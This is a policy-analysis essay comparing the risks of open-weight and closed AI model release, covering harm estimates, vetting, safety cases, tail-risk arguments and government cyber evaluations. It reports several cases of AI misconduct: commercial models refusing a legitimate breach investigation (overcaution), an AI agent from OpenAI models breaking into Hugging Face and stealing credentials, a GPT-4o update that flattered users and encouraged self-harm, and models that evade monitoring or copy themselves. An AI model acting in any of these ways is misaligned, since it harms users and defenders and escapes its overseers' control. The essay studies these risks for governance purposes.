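On these numbers, the largest proportional gap in harm is between models that almost anyone can use and models that only vetted customers can use. Putting an open model behind an ordinary public service would halve the harm, and then limiting that service to vetted customers would reduce it by a further factor of more than 200. Both kinds of service count as "closed", so knowing that a model is closed is little help in estimating how much harm to expect.

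Open weights still add $67.9 billion a year more in harm than the public closed service does, about as much as vetting would save. The parity reply is therefore only partly right here, because a public closed service causes a great deal of harm but open release causes twice as much.

That conclusion depends on an unmeasured factor of 2.0, applied equally to every kind of attacker. Open weights would add $81.5 billion with a factor of 1.2 and $339.5 billion with a factor of 5. Anterola and colleagues make a strong claim only about public access, which adds more than $1 billion a year at every baseline they consider. To get below $1 billion at the central baseline, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. The factors assumed for filtered services are 30 to 40 times that level. Nobody knows whether any real vetting scheme reaches the 1.5% target. Finding out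 would require audits of how often identity checks fail, how often criminals take over approved accounts and how well the company protects its weights.

The assumed protection is also weakest against the most dangerous attackers. The vetted service has a factor of 0.001 for the least skilled criminals and 0.09 for the most capable states, a ninetyfold difference. Vetting therefore reduces the aggregate harm from common crime more than it reduces the risk of rare attacks by capable groups.

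The totals leave out benefits, so they can't show which form of access is best overall. A service that turns away nearly all criminals may also turn away students, small companies and researchers who can't prove who they are or why they need the model.

### What a closed developer can do after release

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that access matters because customers of a closed model send their requests through the developer's system. The developer can therefore check who they are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules. It can notice similar suspicious requests from several accounts, ban those accounts and limit how many requests anyone makes in a day. If it finds a weakness, it can repair the model for every user at once or withdraw it.

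In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

These powers reduce harm only if the developer uses them. Some closed developers also give up part of this control by letting customers fine-tune their models. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies showing how fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards used these services. Offering fine-tuning is riskier than only answering requests, though the developer can still inspect the training examples and shut the service down.

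Open-weight developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, a safeguard that stays with the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences that developers add after training. Some researchers greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats this way, but OpenAI found that its filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. It is also unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

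### Measuring what safeguards are worth

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out a method a developer could use to estimate the value of its safeguards by testing them. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an imaginary closed assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. It treats safeguards as a way to slow attackers down, because the longer it takes to get harmful help, the more attackers give up before they succeed.

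For the model, experts estimate the number of attempts a year (a), the damage from each success (D), and how long attackers are willing to keep trying. They also estimate the chance of success after a given amount of time, both without the assistant and with an unprotected version of it. The developer then pays a red team, a group of skilled testers, to try to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and records how long this takes. A separate test measures how much time an attacker would lose to account bans.

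The risk in each case is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how attackers' time is distributed. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. Safeguards change p(t) by adding the time spent evading them. If an attacker could reach a certain chance of success in 30 days with the unprotected assistant but loses 60 days to the safeguards, they reach it after 90 days. The output is the assistant's uplift, the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk without any assistant.

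The table uses invented numbers and assumes that each month of progress costs the attacker two more months of dealing with safeguards.

| Time invested | Share of attackers | Success without the assistant | Success with it, unprotected | Success with it, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 2.5% |
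| Average | – | 0.13% | 1.4% | 0.46% |

An attacker gets as far in three months with the protected assistant as in one month with the unprotected one. If there are ten attempts a year and each success causes $1 billion of damage, the annual risk is $13 million without the assistant, $140 million with the unprotected version and $46 million with the protected one. The assistant therefore adds $127 million to the annual risk without safeguards and $33 million with them.

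An open-weight model belongs in the unprotected column once a skilled team has removed its refusals and shared the result, because nobody else has to spend time removing them. In this example, open release would add nearly four times as much risk as the protected service. But if the red team could get past the closed model's safeguards in minutes, the two would add about the same risk, and the parity reply would be correct for this kind of attack. A developer can test how large the difference is.

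Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They say some of its assumptions are false, although a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. The model assumes a fixed number of attempts, so it misses people whom the assistant encourages to try. It also covers only novices with less than $30,000, which leaves out the skilled groups that may matter most for rare catastrophes.

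The method also depends on attacks being slow. The imaginary developer keeps testing its safeguards after release and promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month, by restricting access if necessary. In one simulation, the safeguards suddenly fail completely, and the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit because attackers still need time to carry out their plans. A month is fast enough in that case, but it would be far too slow for an attack that takes a few days or needs only a handful of answers.

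### Accumulation when weights stay public

The objection about cumulative risk applies equally to closed models when their developers subtract the existing level of risk, as Clymer and colleagues do. If that level already includes other companies' assistants, twenty closed assistants could each stay below the limit while total risk kept rising.

Developers of closed models can do more to bring the total risk back down. Suppose, as before, that 20 releases have raised the annual risk of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 2.1%, and that developers then invent safeguards that prevent 90% of the misuse of any model that people use through a service. If all 20 models are closed, the risk falls to 0.3%. If all 20 are open, it stays at 2.1%, because people can keep using copies without the new safeguards.

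In practice, some models are open and some are closed. If the best open model matches the fifteenth of the 20 releases, open models account for 1.5 points of the added risk, and only the last 0.5 points depend on closed services. The new safeguards then reduce the total only to 1.65%, because closed developers can control only the risk that comes from their lead over open models.

Retiring old closed models would do little on its own to reduce the total risk, since the newest model can usually do everything its predecessors could. To reduce it, developers have to protect or withdraw their most capable models, which also earn the most money. Published weights remain available even if their developers are willing to give up that income.

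Tse and colleagues describe open release as irreversible, so keeping a model closed for a while lets the developer decide later whether to release it, but delays the benefits of openness. The value of that option depends on how quickly the developer would notice a problem.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model gives attackers an unexpected ability that causes $1 billion of harm a year, and that attackers would use it for three years before something better replaced it. If the model is open, the expected harm is 10% × 3 × $1 billion, or $300 million. If it is closed and the developer withdraws it after three months, the expected harm is $25 million. If the developer takes two years to notice, the expected harm is $200 million, and most of the benefit of keeping the model closed is lost.

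### Harm to many users of closed services

The aggregation objection can count more heavily against a closed service than against an open model. Suppose a closed chatbot has 500 million users and seriously harms one in a million each year, while an open model has 5 million users and seriously harms 20 in a million. The open model is twenty times as dangerous for each user, but the closed service harms 500 people a year and the open model harms 100.

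Recent lawsuits against OpenAI concern this kind of harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October. Florida had brought a similar case in June. The states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted, assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints in the same week.

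These are allegations. The states coordinated their eight complaints, used the same outside lawyers and repeated long passages, so the complaints are not eight independent pieces of evidence. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The complaints can't establish how common such harm is, but they show how harm too rare for a release test to detect could still matter on a service this large.

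A judgment of only the marginal risk of open weights would exclude these cases, because they happened on a closed service. Most involve accidents rather than misuse, so identity checks and bans would not have helped. Correcting the model would help, and a closed developer can deliver the correction to every user at once. In the example above, halving the rate of harm would spare 250 people a year.

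Hosted services, such as the Telegram bot that sexualised images of women, can also produce abusive images on a large scale for people who never download a model. The operator of a hosted "nudify" app may be running an open model, though. Central control lets the operator block every abusive request, but this reduces harm only if the operator wants to reduce it, and an operator whose customers pay for abusive images has no reason to do so.

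Illegal resellers of access to closed models weaken that control even when the original developer is careful. The NCSC linked these resellers to the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks. The developer sees the reseller's account instead of the person using the model, which makes it harder to judge whether requests are suspicious. The developer can still ban the reseller, and attackers must then spend some time and money finding another. A ban would not cut off people who have already downloaded an open model.

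### Rare catastrophes and stolen weights

For tail risk, the parity reply is strongest when a dangerous ability first appears. The most capable models are usually closed, so the first model that could help with a new kind of catastrophe will probably be closed. If open models then reach the same level within a year, keeping the first one closed gives society about a year to prepare. That may be enough time to stockpile some vaccines or repair important software, but it doesn't remove the risk.

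During that year, one serious failure of safeguards could be enough. Blocking 99% of dangerous requests stops most common fraud, but a determined group planning a single attack can keep trying. Repeated attempts take time, which gives the developer of a closed model a chance to notice them that an open-weight developer doesn't have. This is the main advantage of a closed service against slow attacks.

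A closed developer can also lose control of its model's weights through theft. Bengio and colleagues warn that the effects would resemble those of open release, possibly without any of the precautions that a responsible open-weight developer takes. They found no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but thieves have good reason to stay silent and companies may not notice. Research suggests that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. Companies could make some improvements quickly, but securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

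Even a small chance of theft could outweigh the benefits of vetting. If there were a 1% annual chance that thieves published the weights of the model in Anterola and colleagues' calculation, the expected harm from publication would be 1% of $135.8 billion, or about $1.4 billion a year. That is more than four times their total estimate of $0.32 billion for vetted access. Their exposure factor of 0.001 for the least skilled criminals allows at most a 0.05% annual chance of publication, because publication would raise that factor to 2.0. Nobody knows whether the best-protected companies are that secure. The figure for models that only a developer's own staff can use has the same problem.

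However, thieves may not publish the models they steal. A government that stole a rival country's best model would have reason to keep it secret. If it did, the theft would add little to common crime but could still make a large attack by a state more likely.

Companies can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training their own model to imitate its answers. This is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that three American security agencies said in September 2026 that six companies based in China had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. If a company publishes the weights of a model trained this way, some of the closed model's abilities become permanently available in an open one. An assessor who treats open and closed models as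 separate sources of risk would miss this.

### What open models give defenders and researchers

*China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) describes a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models. The attack illustrates both sides of the comparison between open and closed models. An AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, stole credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend.

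*Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (Hua, 2026) reports that after an attack, Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines. It said that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model itself kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

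This account comes from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, but it identifies a real drawback of broad safeguards, which is that a filter that stops 95% of criminals may also stop the people trying to catch them. A closed developer could reduce the problem by approving defenders in advance, and Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI launched a trusted-access programme alongside GPT-5.5 in April 2026. That helps only defenders who have applied before an attack begins. Hugging Face advised having a vetted model ready to run before an incident.

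Open weights also let people outside AI companies study how models work. Some research requires access to a model's internal calculations, which services that only return answers don't provide. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the best available. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that closed developers often adopt safety techniques from work on open models, so some of the benefit reaches users of closed services.

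Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may also be able to use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed models. An open release can therefore make closed services safer or more dangerous. An exposure factor that compares two ways of releasing a single model leaves out both effects.

These benefits don't always require publishing the most capable model. A hospital that needs to keep patient records on its own computers, or a student learning how language models represent facts, may manage well with a year-old model. Defenders whose attackers use the newest models have a better argument for needing the newest weights.

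### Loss of control

Tse and colleagues omit loss of control, a tail risk in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, from their framework's description of how open release changes risk. They say there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does, and that they will add it if such evidence appears.

Z.AI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the statement about the evidence is reasonable. The attack on Hugging Face came from a closed developer's models, so keeping weights private doesn't prevent a model from acting in ways its developer didn't intend. Closed developers also tend to have the most capable models, which they run internally before anyone else can use them.

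There are still reasons to expect open release to matter. If a closed model behaves dangerously and its developer notices, the developer can stop the copies it runs, though not any the model has made of itself elsewhere. Nobody can stop every copy of an open model. Tse and colleagues themselves point out that flaws in a popular open model, including an ability to evade monitoring, can spread to many applications whose developers may never install a correction. But outside researchers might find such a flaw sooner if they can examine the weights.

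The lack of evidence is also weak support for treating open and closed release as equally risky. Open models capable enough to make serious loss of control a concern have existed only briefly, if at all, and people who run them privately have no duty to report what goes wrong. OpenAI's role in the July attack came to light partly because the target company investigated and published its findings.

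## Do tail-risk arguments against open release prove too much?

An argument proves too much when its premises would also rule out something that almost everyone accepts. Libraries help poisoners as well as chemistry students, so an argument for banning anything a poisoner might use would also justify banning libraries. Defenders of open-weight models raise this objection to arguments for withholding a model's weights because of a small chance of catastrophe. If the objection succeeds, it shows that the argument against publishing the weights needs better premises, but not that publishing them is safe.

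### The argument, step by step

A simple version of the tail-risk argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Publishing a model's weights might help someone cause a catastrophe.
2. A catastrophe would be so bad that even a tiny chance of one outweighs the model's ordinary benefits.
3. Nobody can take the weights back.
4. Nobody should do something irreversible whose possible harm outweighs its benefits.
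5. So nobody should publish the weights.

The same premises fit some familiar technologies almost as well. Biology papers explain how viruses infect cells and how to grow them in a laboratory, and a journal can't recall what readers have copied. Strong encryption lets a group hide its plans from the police, and anyone can download the software. Accepting the argument would therefore mean banning much of virology, along with the technology that protects online banking. A search engine might help someone find a recipe for a nerve agent, and it is exempt only because its operator can remove a page from the results, so premise 3 fails.

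Premise 2 does most of the damage. Premises 1 and 3 are true of many things that nobody wants to ban, but the words "even a tiny chance" excuse the person making the argument from estimating the chance. Let p be the probability of catastrophe that a release adds each year, D the damage, and B the yearly benefit that people would lose without the release. Withholding the weights has the higher expected value only if

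p × D > B

If a model is worth $5 billion a year and a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the probability of disaster must exceed 0.05% for the expected loss to outweigh the benefit. If the imagined disaster is a thousand times worse, the threshold falls to one in 2 million. If there is no limit on how large the imagined loss can be, any probability above zero is enough, regardless of the evidence.

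Premise 2 also includes the catastrophes that open release could cause but omits those it could prevent. The knowledge of virology that might help an attacker make a virus also helps other people make a vaccine, which may prevent more deaths than the attacker causes.

### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates where expected-value reasoning can lead when the stakes are unlimited. In the story, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, claiming to have magical powers and promising 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal sees only a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver, and he values the money in the wallet at one happy day. The expected return is 100 happy days, so Pascal, who always maximises expected value, hands over the wallet.

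All the numbers are finite, so the puzzle doesn't depend on infinite values. It works because the mugger can keep raising the promise without making Pascal any more doubtful. Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal resists a similar trick with money. He gives the mugger one chance in 1,000 of repaying ten times the contents of the wallet, but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times as much. As long as his probabilities fall at least as fast as the promises grow, the mugger can't persuade him by promising more.

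*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* retells the story using research on existential risk. The mugger points out that the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. If a billion people are alive at a time on average and each lives for 100 years, 10 quadrillion people could still come to exist. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 10,000 lives in expectation, and someone who accepts the premises could demand great sacrifices to achieve that.

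But one can make equally far-fetched claims in favor of open release. An open model might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving a lone researcher the idea that saves humanity. With no evidence for either claim, a decision-maker has no reason to count one and ignore the other.

Many arguments against open release rely on much higher probabilities than Pascal's mugging does. Righetti's central estimate was that, if AI greatly improved amateurs' laboratory skills, the chance of a deliberate epidemic would be about 1% a year. People insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that. The estimate could be badly wrong, but others can examine and dispute each of its inputs.

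### Probabilities that nobody can check

The charge is more serious if even these larger probabilities are unreliable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. Kapoor was also a lead author of the paper that introduced the current concept of marginal risk.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but there are no past events similar to human extinction caused by AI. Another is to calculate the risk from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late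 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

A good record on other questions may not show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. The two differ only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below that floor. Their average scores differ by about 0.01 on those events, and so by about 0.0001 across all events. Luck changes a single score by thousands of times that amount, so telling the forecasters apart would take around 100 million predictions under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

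Those huge numbers come from mixing rare events with common ones. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent rare events and none happened, people would have good reason, by the 3/n rule, to suspect exaggeration. The obstacle to testing forecasts of AI catastrophe this way is that nobody has 300 comparable events.

This criticism is strongest for extinction and weaker for smaller disasters, because past attacks, past epidemics and trials with novices provide some evidence about those. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, adds that when evidence is thin, policymakers can use tools for describing uncertainty other than asking experts for a single probability.

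Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it isn't legitimate for a democratic state to limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they give restrictions on open models as an example. The state should have more than a guess to justify cutting off people's access to useful technology.

One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't follow from the uncertainty. Someone who sees an open release as endangering bystanders without their consent would put the burden on the developer.

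### Precaution on both sides

Putting the burden on the developer is a form of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should guard against serious harm before scientists are certain of it. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) distinguishes weak versions from strong ones. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 called for a stronger version, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

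Sunstein rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against taking any unproven risk forbids them all. A regulator who bans a new drug until its makers prove it safe exposes patients to the disease it might cure. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they look at one danger at a time. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and neglect the side effects of regulation.

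This paradox doesn't affect the weak version. Sunstein accepts that even a low risk may justify regulation, and he likens precaution to insurance. Someone who wants to delay an open release can therefore avoid the paradox by comparing the dangers of releasing the model with the dangers of delaying it.

Brooks's AI Frontiers essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls the danger of keeping the best models closed "digital feudalism". Workers, small businesses and public agencies would have to rent essential tools from a few companies and wouldn't be able to inspect or adapt them. This dependence could make a catastrophe more likely, even though it isn't one itself. A company or government that controlled the most capable AI might use it to seize or keep power, and people with weaker models might be unable to resist. Restrictions could also leave defenders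 without tools they need during an attack, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help its investigation.

The table uses invented numbers to show how dangers on both sides can affect a decision about one class of models.

| Rare disaster | Deaths if it happens | Annual chance with open release | Annual chance if kept closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate epidemic | 2.5 million | 0.1% | 0.04% |
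| Cyberattack that better-equipped defenders would have stopped | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Violent seizure of power using AI | 10 million | 0.005% | 0.01% |
| Expected deaths per year | – | 3,100 | 2,300 |

On these numbers, keeping the models closed saves 800 lives a year. But if closure made the chance of a violent seizure of power 0.02% instead of 0.01%, expected deaths would rise to 3,300 and open release would be safer. No researcher can measure such a small difference in the chance of such an event.

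The disasters on the two sides need not be equally likely, though, and one company's closed model leading to tyranny is at least as speculative as an open model leading to an epidemic. A short delay in open release also concentrates power much less than a permanent gap between open and closed models would. Open release may not spread power very far either. Brooks concedes that only a few well-funded firms may be able to build the most capable models, and that those firms may stop sharing them.

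Brooks also argues that risk depends on how confident people are in their estimates, as well as on probability and consequences. This is right if it means that regulators should demand better evidence before imposing costly rules, but not if it means that a poorly understood risk is a smaller one. Suppose the added annual chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.001% or 0.1%. The average, about 0.05%, already accounts for the uncertainty, so reducing it for lack of confidence would count the same uncertainty twice.

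His comparisons also favor open models too much. He says that people wouldn't accept restrictions on speech, groceries, electricity or the web without specific evidence of harm. But an argument that required a credible way for one person to kill millions wouldn't justify restricting groceries, because nobody has described such a way to use them.

### What could limit the argument

People who favour restrictions have offered several ways to do this. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) confined their claim to models that do a broad range of mental tasks well, often as well as a human or better. They said some such models, likely to appear in the near future, might be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially". They accepted that openness had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI.

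The table applies each of five possible limits on the tail-risk argument to two technologies that almost everyone accepts and one kind of publication that many people would restrict. A limit separates the cases well if it exempts only the two technologies from the argument.

| Limit on the argument | Search engines | Strong encryption | Instructions for making a virus more contagious |
|---|---|---|---|
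| It applies only to highly capable AI models | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| It requires evidence of a route to mass harm | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| It applies only to irreversible steps | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| It requires a cheaper, safer alternative | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| It ignores probabilities below a set floor | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not exempt |

A threshold of general ability exempts search engines and encryption, but only because they aren't AI models. It would also exempt a specialised biology model that could design viruses but had little general ability. A threshold that measures dangerous abilities directly works better, and meeting it would be part of the evidence for a route to mass harm. Seger and colleagues move in this direction by asking developers to test for dangerous capabilities, including those that users could add by fine-tuning.

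Requiring evidence of a route to disaster means breaking the disaster into steps and looking for evidence for each one. An attacker might need to obtain a method, carry it out, avoid detection and cause harm that spreads. Encryption can help with avoiding detection, but it supplies none of the other steps. Instructions for making a virus more contagious help with the hardest steps. The evidence has to come from tests, trials or past attempts, because a writer can always invent a plausible story.

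People have already applied the tail-risk argument to a few biology papers. In December 2011, a US advisory board asked two research teams to leave out key details of experiments that had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The board reversed its advice the following spring, and journals published both papers in 2012. Reasonable people disagreed about the result, but few objected to weighing the danger before publication. It would be absurd to apply the argument to all of virology, but not to papers like these.

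Irreversibility, which Seger and colleagues emphasise, does not by itself stop the tail-risk argument from applying too widely. The code for strong encryption, once published, is as hard to recall as a model's weights. Permanence makes a mistake more harmful but not more likely, so it matters only after someone has shown that the danger is real. Some effects of restriction are also hard to reverse, since a company that dominates a market for years may be difficult to dislodge.

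A less costly restriction can be justified with less evidence. Suppose an open model would bring benefits of $5 billion a year for three years, and a supervised service would preserve 80% of them. Withholding the model completely would cost $15 billion, while offering only the service for the first six months and then releasing the model would cost $0.5 billion. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, complete withholding is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of one by more than 0.15 percentage points, whereas the six-month delay needs to lower it by only 0.005 points.

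Seger and colleagues recommend staged release of this kind and special access for researchers and auditors. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a similar system of tiers, in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that it is safe. A delay reduces risk only if someone uses the time to test the model or strengthen defences. Encryption differs because the usual compromise, a secret way in for the police, could weaken protection for everyone if criminals found it.

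Brooks would also accept some low-burden measures. He suggests that governments could, if necessary, require outside testing before release, with the results shared with public safety institutes, and a written explanation of the decision. He opposes a general policy of making open models lag behind closed ones. He therefore disagrees with Seger and colleagues less about testing than about what a developer should do when the tests leave serious doubt.

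Ignoring all probabilities below some floor, such as one in a million, would stop Pascal's mugger. But a floor applied to each release separately, like any limit on single releases, lets many small risks add up, so it should apply to a whole policy. A floor also doesn't explain why people accept search engines, which have billions of users and may well raise the chance of a disaster by more than one in a million. People accept them because their benefits are enormous and nobody has an equally useful substitute that is much safer.

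### GPT-2 and Llama 2

Defenders of open release often point to earlier warnings that seem exaggerated in hindsight. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, in February 2019, it published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

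The tail-risk argument gave no reason to withhold GPT-2, because the model had no ability that could lead to mass deaths. The fears OpenAI announced were about aggregate harm. Those fears could still justify a short delay, since staged release had few drawbacks and a published model can't be recalled. The lack of strong evidence of misuse is reassuring but not conclusive, because a reader often can't tell whether a program wrote a spam message.

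Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023. Later that year, Seger and colleagues discussed the release and judged that AI had arguably not yet reached the level needed for the most extreme risks. By their judgment Llama 2 was below that level, so the absence of a catastrophe doesn't contradict them. Brooks recalls that American legislators were already alarmed by the first Llama model, and he counts 140,000 models that developers had since built from the Llama family. Those adaptations suggest that a ban would have prevented useful work, though their number doesn't measure how useful they were.

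The two episodes should seriously damage the credibility of someone who thought a catastrophe was likely, but barely affect that of someone who thought it was possible but unlikely. Someone who gave each model a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe would have put the chance of two safe releases at only 25%, while someone who gave each a 1% chance would have put it at 98%.

The GPT-2 episode gives a reason to distrust a developer's first impression of its own model. OpenAI could study GPT-2 closely and still appears to have overestimated the immediate danger. Companies may also benefit when people think their products are frighteningly powerful. A warning based on outsiders' tests deserves more weight.

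### A model that can break into a network

In 2026 such tests produced very different results. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that featured in the cybercrime estimate, and estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that Anthropic's closed model was the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues later used a figure of 6 in 10. The simulated network was small and poorly protected, and nobody was defending it.

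AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two closed OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. At that price, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts.

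AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so the results are a reasonable guide to what an attacker could do with a similar open model after removing its refusals. They provide little evidence about what a customer could do with the public service.

The safe releases of GPT-2 in 2019 and Llama 2 in 2023 can't show that publishing such a model would be safe. AISI notes that as recently as 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. Neither GPT-2 nor Llama 2 could have carried out a long attack alone, so optimists and pessimists about today's models would both have predicted that releasing those two would cause no major cyberattack. Brooks's August 2025 statement that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages is also out of date for hacking.

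A model with these abilities clearly passes a capability threshold for hacking, but the evidence of a route to mass harm is incomplete. Killing thousands of people or cutting off a country's electricity would take much more than breaking into a company. Mythos Preview failed another AISI test, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure doesn't show how well it would handle the equipment itself. The evidence for aggregate harm is much stronger, because criminals already make money by breaking into ordinary companies. For this model, the risk of many costly crimes is a better argument for restricting the weights than the risk of one catastrophe.

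Publishing the weights would also be irreversible, and less burdensome alternatives exist. A developer whose model could break into well-protected networks could release it in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, but over a longer period. A rule that ignores tiny probabilities wouldn't exempt the release, because some break-ins would almost certainly succeed.

The alternatives will be useful only for a limited time if open models catch up quickly, and estimates of how far they trail closed models vary. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint study of an open-weight model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).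 Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on an index of hacking ability, scores about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier.

An overall index can't show whether GLM-5.3 could complete either of AISI's simulated attacks. But if the same lag holds for these tasks, an open-weight model would match September's GPT-6 Astra in March or April 2027. Until then, defenders can use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses in their own networks.

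## What rules would count cumulative and tail risk?

Limiting the risk each release adds does not limit the total risk. Other rules could limit or at least track the total, but each fails to cover some kind of risk.

| Rule | Risk that builds up over releases | Many small harms | Rare catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure every model against a fixed early baseline | Counted, up to the highest threshold | Missed if the test concerns one user's abilities | Counted only through capability |
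| Set a threshold for harm from a single incident | Missed | Missed | Counted |
| Limit expected harm per year | Counted if the baseline is fixed | Counted | Counted if anyone can estimate it |
| Cap the combined risk from all developers | Counted | Counted if the cap covers annual harm | Counted if anyone can estimate it |
| Release models in stages | Reduced, if defenders use the time | Reduced slightly | Reduced, if testers find the danger |
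| Review past releases | Counted, but after the weights are public | Counted if someone collects the data | Mostly missed |

### A baseline that stays put

OpenAI has kept the tools of 2021 as its baseline for biological and chemical weapons since its 2025 Preparedness Framework, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a fixed date only for this threshold. The lowest tier for hacking covers help equivalent to "publicly available resources", with no date, and those resources now include open-weight models that find software flaws. The middle tier covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks. A company could argue that a bottleneck no longer exists if an earlier model has already removed it, although OpenAI's examples, such as automating a complete attack, limit that argument.

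OpenAI runs the tests and makes the decision, with advice from an internal safety group and outside experts. It can also change the baseline, for instance in its planned revision of the Preparedness Framework. A baseline set by law or by an outside body would be harder to change.

A company can also weaken a fixed baseline without changing its date, by raising the amount of help it counts as "meaningful". Even honest testers can't easily recruit people in 2027 who have only the tools of 2021, because search engines now show AI-written answers and many students have learned with chatbots. One solution is to keep the results of an old control group, such as the internet-only group in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, and give later participants the same tasks.

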